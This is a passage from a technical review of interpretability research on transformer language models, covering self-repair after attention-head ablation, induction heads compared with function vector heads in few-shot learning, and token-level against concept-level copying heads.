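McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly what the backup heads respond to. They removed only one part of the name movers' output from the signal reaching the later heads, the part that directly raises the score of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed their contributions, so they must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output.

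### Repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, had taught GPT-2 small to cope with missing heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. (They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.)

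Researchers removed one attention layer at a time while a language model completed 1,209 factual prompts, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the predicted token's score when every later component is held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers remove the layer and let the rest of the model respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers that use the missing output should fail too, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

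In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs tend to lower the score of the predicted token in the intact model, and they lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Whole layers are large targets, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead and tested models from several families on general text. They defined:

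self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and on average it was incomplete. For the same head, the model recovered almost nothing on some tokens and more than it had lost on others.

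Part of the repair was a side effect of normalization. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the other components usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions to the scores larger. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The size of this effect depends on the ablation method, and zero ablation can disturb the length the most. For one head in the last attention layer of a small model, zero ablation shortened the stream on every token examined, while resampling did so on 91% of them.

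Other repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the removed head. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. Yet in the small model where Rushing and Nanda checked whether the same neurons responded each time, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

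They also reported anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to self-repair. If so, redundancy better explains why GPT-2 medium could still copy without its top five induction heads.

### Compensation that was already there

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and that the knockout releases them.

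A knockout compares a model only with and without a signal, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on when the signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it claimed. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

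They then set the core to values between those it takes on the two statements. They call the setting the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two values and no longer indicates whether the statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. At each dose they measured the contribution of later directions to the right verdict. (A direction is a fixed vector that a neuron or head adds to the residual stream in varying amounts.) Their law is a straight line:

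contribution at dose λ = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own is −0.195 and γ is −0.653:

| Dose | State of the core | Neuron's contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.85 |
| 0 | Neutral | −0.20 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.46 |

In the intact model, this neuron pushes the output away from the correct verdict. Neutralizing the core improves the neuron's contribution by 0.65. This looks like repair, but the neuron applies the same rule to its inputs before and after the change.

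Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the other 16, which weaken along with the core, relays. The slope test shows whether each direction responds to the core, not whether the response is linear. The evidence for linearity is that lines fitted to three doses predicted two further doses fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve with a quadratic term predicted those doses better, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that the data do not favor a line over other smooth curves. The response levels off beyond full reversal. Their main argument requires only that the response be gradual.

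They repeated the test on GPT-2 small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backup heads, so they were already responding to the name movers before any knockout, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding about their attention. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the next largest. Of the three heads that did not follow the law, two barely responded, and L11H10 had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled L10H7.

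A negative slope means that a head contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, not that it works against the right answer. By their fitted values, roughly ten of the 52 counterweights support the right verdict in the intact model, and support it more once the core is neutral. Whether to call such a part a backup or a released counterweight is largely a matter of wording, but the claim that its response is gradual and present from the start is substantive.

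The account might also explain some of the noise in earlier work. Mean ablation inserts a fixed value, which amounts to a different dose on each prompt. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 8% of sentence pairs for L9H9 and in 40% for L9H6. The same nominal knockout can therefore disturb the model quite differently from one prompt to another.

The evidence is narrow. The four larger models did only one task, which ended in a single word, and the cores were neurons, not attention heads. The researchers also selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 need not hold elsewhere. The evidence on heads comes from ten heads in one small model. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out parts that stay inactive until a knockout. They found that the change in the stream's length explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked,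 far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, reversing a signal need not shorten the stream as deleting a head does.

### How repair distorts a dissociation

Self-repair can hide a real loss in the target ability. If a researcher judged the name movers' role in name completion only by the damaged model's score, the 5% drop would suggest that these heads hardly matter. The damaged model can still complete the sentence, but the intact model does so largely through the name movers.

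It can also make an ability that uses the removed heads look spared. In this invented example, the same heads contribute equally to two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in the intact model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Direct contribution of the removed heads | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Restored by later components | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Logit difference after the knockout | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The tasks differ only in how well later components make up for the loss, so the knockout damages Task 2 and spares Task 1. This looks like a single dissociation, and the usual inference would be that Task 1 does not depend on the removed heads, which is wrong here. A matched random control would not reveal the error, because it shows only that the chosen heads matter more than others for Task 2.

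A reverse knockout makes it less likely that repair alone explains the dissociation. To produce a double dissociation, later components would have to make up for the first set of heads on one task and for the second set on the other. This is possible because the components that respond to a knockout vary with the text.

Researchers can test for hidden dependence by measuring the removed heads' direct effect on the spared task in the intact model. A large effect would suggest that the task survived through repair. A small effect is weaker evidence that the task did not depend on those heads, because the measure misses heads that work through other heads, such as the four that steer the name movers. Researchers can also rank the heads again after the first knockout, as Wang and colleagues did, and remove those that have become important. If the spared ability then collapses, and removing the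 same number of random heads does not cause this, the ability probably relied on the first set in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will hide important heads. Repair is usually partial, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of a head's effect seldom changes which ones stand out. This reassurance applies mainly to claims that a knockout damages an ability, since a large loss shows that repair did not prevent it. A claim that a knockout spares an ability depends on a small loss, which repair can produce. Wu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct can still answer directly without its retrieval heads, but they relied on scores alone, so repair remains a possible explanation.

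## Induction heads against function vector heads

When Crosbie and Shutova removed the 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest induction scores, the model almost entirely lost the ability to learn a labeling rule from examples. On the rival account, few-shot learning depends mostly on function vector heads, which write a summary of the task into the residual stream instead of copying a token. Comparing the two accounts requires removing both kinds of head from the same model, as does showing a double dissociation.

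### A vector that stands for a task

Given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a language model will probably answer "down". It can't have copied the answer, because "down" doesn't occur in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal state that represents the task. They ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on many antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token. When they added that average at layer 12 while the model read a new word with no examples, the model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

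Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". To keep information about the question out of the vector, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy word and saved the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then inserted this vector into a run on "Corn →" alone. Over 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor the vector.

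When the prompt demonstrated one task and the inserted vector came from another, the model performed the vector's task between 77% and 95% of the time in the three reported task pairs. So in these tasks the later layers seem to use the vector and make little use of the examples.

### Finding the heads that write it

The residual stream holds the output of every earlier component, so the experiments above don't show which heads matter. Todd and colleagues scored each head in three steps:

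1. They ran the model on intact prompts for a task and averaged the head's output at the last token.
2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, up:", which no longer demonstrate a rule.
3. In that second run, they replaced the head's output with its average from the first step and recorded how far the probability of the right answer rose.

function vector score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

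If the model gives "down" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement (invented figures), the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The head's final score is its average over many prompts and tasks.

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of 448 heads. They cluster in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs on a task is the function vector for that task. Adding it about a third of the way up the model raised accuracy on questions without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These averages cover six tasks and count only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked inside ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and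 55.2% with it.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a function vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector is closer to a blend of examples than to an abstract rule, and function vector heads differ less from heads that retrieve examples than their name implies.

### Two sets of heads in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models (seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B) with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They counted the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens as induction heads, and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads.

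In seven models, no head was in both top-2% sets, and in the other five the sets shared 5–15% of their heads. This low overlap is weak evidence of separation, because chance alone would produce almost none. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has about 20, and two unrelated sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average.

In the full rankings for most models, the typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranks about as high by function vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly between rank 51 and rank 102. A researcher who removes the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove many of the best function vector heads, and could attribute the damage to the wrong kind of head.

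### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion to separate the effects of the two kinds of head. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and removed the next one on the list instead. When they removed function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score.

They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They also measured the token-loss difference on ordinary text (the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th; higher is better).

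Without exclusion, removing either kind lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Function vector heads mattered more, but the gap narrowed as the knockouts grew, and so did the difference between the two sets of removed heads. With exclusion, the results depended on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Below 160 million | Both knockouts do similar damage in the smallest model | Neither knockout does much more damage than random heads |
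| Over 345 million | Removing function vector heads does more damage | Removing induction heads does more damage |
| Over 1 billion | Removing induction heads does about as much damage as removing random heads | Removing induction heads still does more damage, but the gap shrinks with size |

In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads leaves few-shot accuracy higher than removing function vector heads does, but the token-loss difference is higher when function vector heads are removed.

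Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier work credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that were also function vector heads. But in seven of their 12 models, the top-2% sets share no heads, so excluding shared heads can't change a knockout of up to 2%. In those models, shared heads can explain only the damage from larger knockouts. Crosbie and Shutova had already seen a large loss on their letter tasks after removing only 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B. That model was not one of the 12, but if its top sets are as separate as those in most of them, shared heads can't account for that result.

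The tasks also differ. The labels in the letter tasks were arbitrary, so the model had to find the right one in the prompt and repeat it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require something the model already knows, such as a capital city or a plural, so the examples only have to show which fact to produce. Induction heads could matter for the letter tasks and hardly at all for tasks like these.

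### The crossed result and the six conditions

Yin and Steinhardt's design meets several of the six conditions for a sound dissociation. They computed function vector scores on 26 tasks and tested the knockouts on 19 others, eight of which were new. They reported whole curves with a random control for both measures, and removed random heads from specific layers as another check. Zero ablation and inserting another head's output both gave similar results.

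The two rankings, however, are not equally suited to the test. The function vector score measures how much a head raises the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, which is close to what few-shot accuracy measures. The induction score depends only on whether a head attends to the right place in random text. So it is less surprising that the function vector ranking finds heads that matter for few-shot accuracy. Ranking the induction heads by their causal effect on copying would have made the comparison fairer.

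Yin and Steinhardt also did not test copying itself, so it isn't clear how much removing the induction heads impaired it. In Wang's experiment on GPT-2 small, the five induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the copying gain. If copying also partly survived Yin and Steinhardt's knockouts in larger models, that could explain both why few-shot accuracy held up and why the token-loss difference fell less.

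The evidence also lacks a test without examples. A knockout that destroyed a model's knowledge of French would also lower its few-shot accuracy in translating into French. Removing function vector heads and then giving the model the same questions as plain instructions, without examples, would show how much of the damage is specific to learning from examples.

The weakest part of the result is the token-loss difference itself. Because it ignores damage that is equal at both positions, it can make two knockouts seem to cross when one of them is worse throughout, as in these invented figures:

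| | Loss at the 50th token | Loss at the 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function vector heads removed | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Removing the function vector heads does no harm as measured by the difference in loss between the two positions, but it raises the loss at both positions more than removing the induction heads does. If it also lowers few-shot accuracy more, it is the more damaging knockout on both loss and accuracy, and a single shared resource could explain all of these results.

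### A replication in 2026

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablation with exclusion on models they had trained themselves, and also measured the loss at each position. Their reference model has 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. They trained two variants on the same 100 billion tokens. They started the grown model with four layers and repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers until it had 36. The looped model passes the text through one block of eight layers twice.

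In all three models, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. This extends the crossed result to new models and a different collection of text.

The losses at each position show a different pattern, at least when 9% of heads were knocked out. Past the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did. The damage from removing function vector heads then stayed roughly level as the text went on, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing, as in the invented table. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important for late tokens, but in the reference model, which is built in the usual way, function vector heads remained more important throughout.

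In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function vector heads harmed both few-shot performance and late-token prediction more than removing induction heads did. Which removal does more harm differs between the two measures only if the second measure is the difference between early and late losses. In the grown and looped models, it also differs when the second measure is late-token loss, which is better evidence that the two kinds of head contribute different things.

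Kapl and colleagues also found that induction heads matter more for few-shot performance in the grown and looped models than in the reference model, at least in the larger knockouts. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads were copies of two heads that had formed in the four-layer stage. The way developers build a model therefore affects how much its few-shot learning relies on induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt's finding that these heads hardly matter in large models may not hold for every design.

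### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt tracked the attention heads of the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising until the end of training.

Many heads that ended training as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers saw no head make the opposite change.

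Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. They favor the first, that induction is a simpler mechanism from which a model develops the more effective function vector mechanism. This fits the order of events, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so it can't be the only route. The second is that function vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention among several functions. Yin and Steinhardt doubt this because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage. Eight snapshots cannot show whether the early induction stage is necessary or only common.

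Whether function vector heads develop out of induction heads matters to the claim that the two abilities are separate. A knockout in a finished model shows which parts the model uses now, but not whether it needed one ability to acquire the other. If function vector heads could develop only out of induction heads, a model that never learned to copy would never learn from examples either, even if knockouts cleanly separated the two abilities in a finished model. Researchers have to intervene in training to find out.

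### Training a model not to copy

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, whenever a pair of neighboring tokens had occurred earlier in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the training loss, so the model gained nothing by using an induction head to predict it. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

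The method suppressed copying. At step 5,000, the normal model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the model trained without the reward for copying. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying wasn't due to having fewer tokens to learn from. Of the 128 heads in the normal model, 12 had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, but one did in the model trained without the reward.

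To measure few-shot learning, they used 34 tasks that they call abstractive, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the input, such as a country's capital. In some of these, the right answer can still turn up among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded such examples. The table gives average accuracy with five examples:

| Model size and test | Normal training | Copying not rewarded |
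|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion, right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion, ordinary examples | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion, right answer never among the examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Few-shot learning survived on average in the model trained without the reward for copying, and function vector heads still formed. Removing these heads did more damage than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores. Two more training runs of the smaller models, with different random seeds, showed similar patterns.

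The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the smaller models, accuracy at turning verbs into the past tense rose from 55.3% to 78.2%, but accuracy at labeling the sentiment of a sentence fell from 64.6% to 17.4%. Sentiment labels recur among the examples, so a model can do well by repeating one of them. Accuracy at choosing the first item from a list of three, where the answer is always in the prompt, fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. Losing the ability to copy thus lowered accuracy on tasks that call for a word in the prompt, but not on tasks that call for a new word. This supports the suggestion that Crosbie and Shutova's labeling tasks depended on induction heads.

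The gains in the second and fourth rows of the table are harder to interpret. If every example in a sentiment prompt has the label "negative" and the right answer is "positive", a model that learns from its examples has good reason to answer "negative", but the test counts that as wrong. The training method also probably discouraged copying rather than just failing to reward it. Because it ignored tokens that completed a repeated pair, the model was never trained to predict such repetition and may have learned to avoid it. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in that model lowered the score of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. The results with ordinary examples are therefore more reliable for comparing few-shot learning. Some tasks are also so hard for these models that a drop in performance would hardly show, such as translation, where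 the smaller models scored 4.3% and 6.1%.

The experiment shows that function vector heads can develop without the sudden appearance of strong induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. It doesn't quite show that they can develop without any induction stage, because prefix matching was weaker but still present.

Şahin and colleagues also clarify what the token-loss difference measures. In the normal model it jumped early in training, and in the model that wasn't rewarded for copying it got worse. When they computed it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So on ordinary text the measure mostly tracks copying. That makes the induction half of Yin and Steinhardt's crossing easier to believe, since the damaged ability is probably copying. The measure still misses damage that is spread evenly over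 a text.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, without using extra compute. The exercises strengthened the induction heads but hardly changed few-shot performance on standard benchmarks, where the best variant at 1 billion parameters scored 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On simple tasks of the kind Todd and colleagues used, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

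Yet Sabry and Belz also report that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing matched random heads, most of all in the models trained only on natural text. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found no such difference in models above 1 billion parameters. But Sabry and Belz used smaller models and chose heads by copying score alone, without excluding function vector heads. Their layers have only 12 to 24 heads, so 2% of a layer is less than one head, and they probably removed at least one per layer, or 4–8% of the model's heads. A set that large can easily include function vector heads. Repeating the experiment without removing function vector heads would show whether the induction heads themselves were responsible.

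## Copying word for word against copying by meaning

The induction heads in the experiments so far copy one token at a time. This lets them repeat a random string, but not translate "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", where both the tokens and their number change. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that language models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word and work in parallel with the token induction heads. They removed each kind of head from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and checked which sorts of copying failed.

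### Telling the two kinds of head apart

Some models split the word "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word, a head that copies token by token needs to carry only "w". A head that copies the whole word should also carry information about "ax", although the model won't need it until one step later. Feucht and colleagues built a test on this difference, using activation patching:

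1. They wrote an intact prompt with random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a new line, the same random tokens again, and "w". The first half shows how the word continues.
2. They made a corrupted prompt by replacing everything in the first half with other tokens, so that it held nothing to copy.
3. They ran the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token before the final "w" they inserted one head's output from the intact run.
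4. They measured how far the probability of "ax" rose at the next position.

With c₂ for the second token of the word:

concept copying score = average over words of [P(c₂ | corrupted prompt, head's output replaced) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

For the token copying score, they put random tokens in place of the word and measured the first of them, r₁:

token copying score = average over random strings of [P(r₁ | corrupted prompt, head's output replaced) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

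The words were 1,024 names of people and things, such as "Paul Chambers", from a collection of factual statements. A head might make the second token of a name more likely only because it copies several tokens at once, whatever they are. To check this, the researchers also measured the effect on the second token of the random strings. In every model, the largest effects for random strings were at most a third as large as those for names.

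The concept copying scores are tiny. The best head in Llama-2-7B, head 1 of layer 14, raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and the second-best head scores about a tenth of that. The ranking below the top head therefore depends on very small differences and could be noisy.

Mostly different heads rank high on the two scores. The scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers.

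### Where the heads look

Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Suppose a phrase containing "the windowpane" occurs twice, and the model has just reached the second "the". Its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its concept heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Earlier studies had found that models store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, because the model hasn't read the whole word before then.

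To test this beyond one example, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's attention to the next token in random strings and to the last token of names. They weighted attention by the size of the information at each token, because heads often attend to an unimportant token at the start of the text. In Llama-2-7B, token copying scores correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of names. A few heads do both. The third-best token-copying head also attends to the ends of words, and the researchers suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

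Some of the best concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token copying scores earlier in training, much as some function vector heads start out as induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Concept heads probably don't need a strong copying stage, because Şahin and colleagues report that these heads still developed in the model trained without a reward for copying.

### Vocabulary lists

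For the knockouts, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts containing a numbered list of ten words and a second list that stops after nine, so the model has to supply the tenth. In a translation prompt, the first list might be in French and the second in English. Other prompts asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalized words, or an exact copy of the first list, which held either English words or nonsense made of random tokens.

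Each task had 1,024 prompts. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right, and the researchers excluded translation pairs that began with the same token, so copying a token could not pass for translating. They mean-ablated the top heads by each score in growing numbers. Results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Survives |
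| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Survive | Fall sharply |
| Copying English words | Survives | Survives |
| Capitalizing English words | Survives | Survives |

This is a crossed pattern, so a single shared resource is an unlikely explanation.

Performance on tasks that depend on meaning also declines when enough token heads are removed, but much more slowly than nonsense copying. The researchers plotted every score as a share of the intact model's, which hides how good the model originally was at each task. Llama-2-7B was poor at synonyms even when intact, so the survival of that task is weaker evidence than the survival of translation.

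### Why English words survive both knockouts

Nonsense has no meaning to copy, so only token heads can reproduce it. A translation shares few tokens with the original, so it needs concept heads. An English word can be copied either way. If the two kinds of head work in parallel, English copying should survive either knockout, as it did. If they were two stages of a single process, either knockout would make English copying fail.

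A simpler explanation may be that copying a familiar word is too easy for knockouts of this size to damage. Removing both sets of heads together would help to test this. If there are parallel routes, English copying should then collapse, falling much further than after removing the same total number of heads from one set. Feucht and colleagues removed the sets separately.

### The exceptions and the missing control

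Llama-3-8B behaves much like Llama-2-7B, except that capitalization seems to use both kinds of head. In each of the other two models, only one of the two knockouts is selective. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B also damages nonsense copying, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. The top-ranked concept and token heads overlap more in these models than in the Llama models, which may account for some of the extra damage.

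Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for Pythia-6.9B. They note that it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion, and they suggest that its two kinds of induction may still be partly fused. That is possible, but a comparison of four models that differ in many ways can't establish it.

Word length also matters. The researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7B with 256 prompts per task, grouping words by number of tokens. Removing concept heads hurt the translation of single-token French words less than that of longer words, but still more than it hurt verbatim copying. When a word is a single token, the next token is the whole word, so token heads may be able to help. The separation between translation and verbatim copying was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

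The experiment meets most of the six conditions for a sound double dissociation. The researchers chose the heads using names and random strings, then tested them on vocabulary lists. The concept copying score involves no translation, synonyms or antonyms, yet it finds heads that all three tasks depend on. The researchers also report whole curves and run both knockouts in the same model.

The study does not report a knockout of random heads. The two sets of heads are partial controls for each other because they are the same size and knocking out each set spares the ability that knocking out the other destroys. But the sets lie at different depths, and perhaps removing almost any heads from the early-middle layers harms translation more than copying. Knocking out random heads from the same layers would settle this.

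### Paraphrase in place of copying

In a separate test, Feucht and colleagues gave models a sentence twice and let them write it a third time. Llama-2-7B copied the sentence exactly with no heads removed, but paraphrased it with the top 32 token heads removed, about 3% of its 1,024 heads. The sentence, from a Nabokov novel, describes a man rereading his comments on a poet's lines. The model changed "In many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times" and "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". It left out "not without pleasure" but kept the rest of the meaning.

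Llama-3-8B did something similar with computer code. Given a four-line Python loop that collects every second item of a list, the model without its top 32 token heads wrote a single line that does the same thing. Other models' paraphrases were less faithful. Llama-2-7B's version of the code does something different from the original, and Pythia-6.9B wrote that it had found the comments "to be, in general, true", which is not in the original. Pythia-6.9B stayed much closer to the text when only 16 heads were removed and more of the sentence was supplied.

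These are individual examples, with no comparison to random knockouts. Still, general damage would more likely produce garbled text than a shorter sentence with nearly the same content, so the examples fit the idea that a route for meaning survives the knockouts.

The same kind of test gave a worse result when the models had to write out a list of ten English words themselves. Llama-2-7B without its 32 token heads wrote sentences that used some of the words. Llama-3-8B copied the words but dropped the numbers, and OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of the words. The accuracy test is easier because the prompt already contains nine correctly copied words. Llama-2-7B may therefore be able to copy English words without its token heads only when the prompt makes it very clear that copying is the task.

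### The analogy with deep dyslexia

The term "dual route" comes from research on reading. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could understand the meanings of written words but couldn't access their sounds or spellings, which psychologists call deep dyslexia. In 1973 they described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people can't read a word without sounding it out. Many psychologists explain the two conditions by proposing two reading routes, a lexical route that recognizes whole words and a sublexical route that turns letters into sounds by rule.

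On the project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, the researchers describe removing token heads as "giving the model deep dyslexia". The likeness is real: in both cases, exact form is lost and meaning mostly remains. It has limits, though:

- The patient replaced single words with related ones. As the researchers acknowledge, the models mostly rearrange phrases, and swaps such as "times" for "cases" are less common.
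- The patient had trouble with the word in front of him. A model without token heads still receives every token as before, and has to read the words to translate them. What it loses is the ability to carry exact tokens forward from earlier text.
- The sublexical route converts letters into sounds. Token heads convert nothing, since they reproduce the tokens they attend to. A model without concept heads can therefore copy any word correctly, and has no obvious equivalent of the errors that people make when they have to sound out an irregularly spelled word.

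### Meaning or task

To translate a word, a model must represent the word's meaning, the fact that the task is translation, and the target language. Removing the heads that carry information about the task or the language would damage translation, just as removing concept heads does.

In each Llama model, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, by a large margin. When Feucht and colleagues removed function vector heads, performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms fell too, while tasks that token heads can handle held up better. Removing concept heads and removing function vector heads therefore cause much the same deficit, so the deficit alone isn't enough to determine what either set contributes.

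Patching distinguishes copying by meaning from copying word for word. In one experiment, researchers saved the outputs of Llama-2-7B's concept heads at the last token while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese, so the concept heads had changed the word but not the output language. The effect was strongest when the researchers patched about 80 heads, which is also the number of knocked-out heads that produced the largest gap between translation and nonsense copying.

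Function vector heads affected the language of the model's output but not its meaning. When the researchers took these heads' outputs from a French-to-English translation and inserted them into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. The procedure didn't work for every pair of languages. For example, it failed to change the output from Chinese to Italian.

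These results support the claim that concept heads carry meaning in a form that isn't tied to one language. They don't show how much of the damage in the vocabulary lists came from losing meanings and how much from losing the shared top head. Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion could address this by removing concept heads while keeping every strong function vector head.

The researchers also used the concept heads to read meanings out of a model. They combined the output-value parts of the top heads into one matrix, which they call a concept lens, and applied it to the residual stream at the last token of "cardinals". Depending on the prompt, the result pointed to birds, baseball or the Catholic Church, which is further evidence that these heads pick up the sense of a word in context.

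### Language heads and translation heads

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for a similar division in the translation of whole sentences. They split the task into choosing the right language and expressing the same meaning, and built a corrupted prompt for each part. All prompts began with five example translations:

- To find language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. The examples still showed that the task was translation, but not which language to use.
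- To find translation heads, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. The examples now showed the language but not that the two sentences should match.

They then inserted each head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the log probability of the correct token rose. They covered 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used one set of sentences to find the heads and another to run the knockouts.

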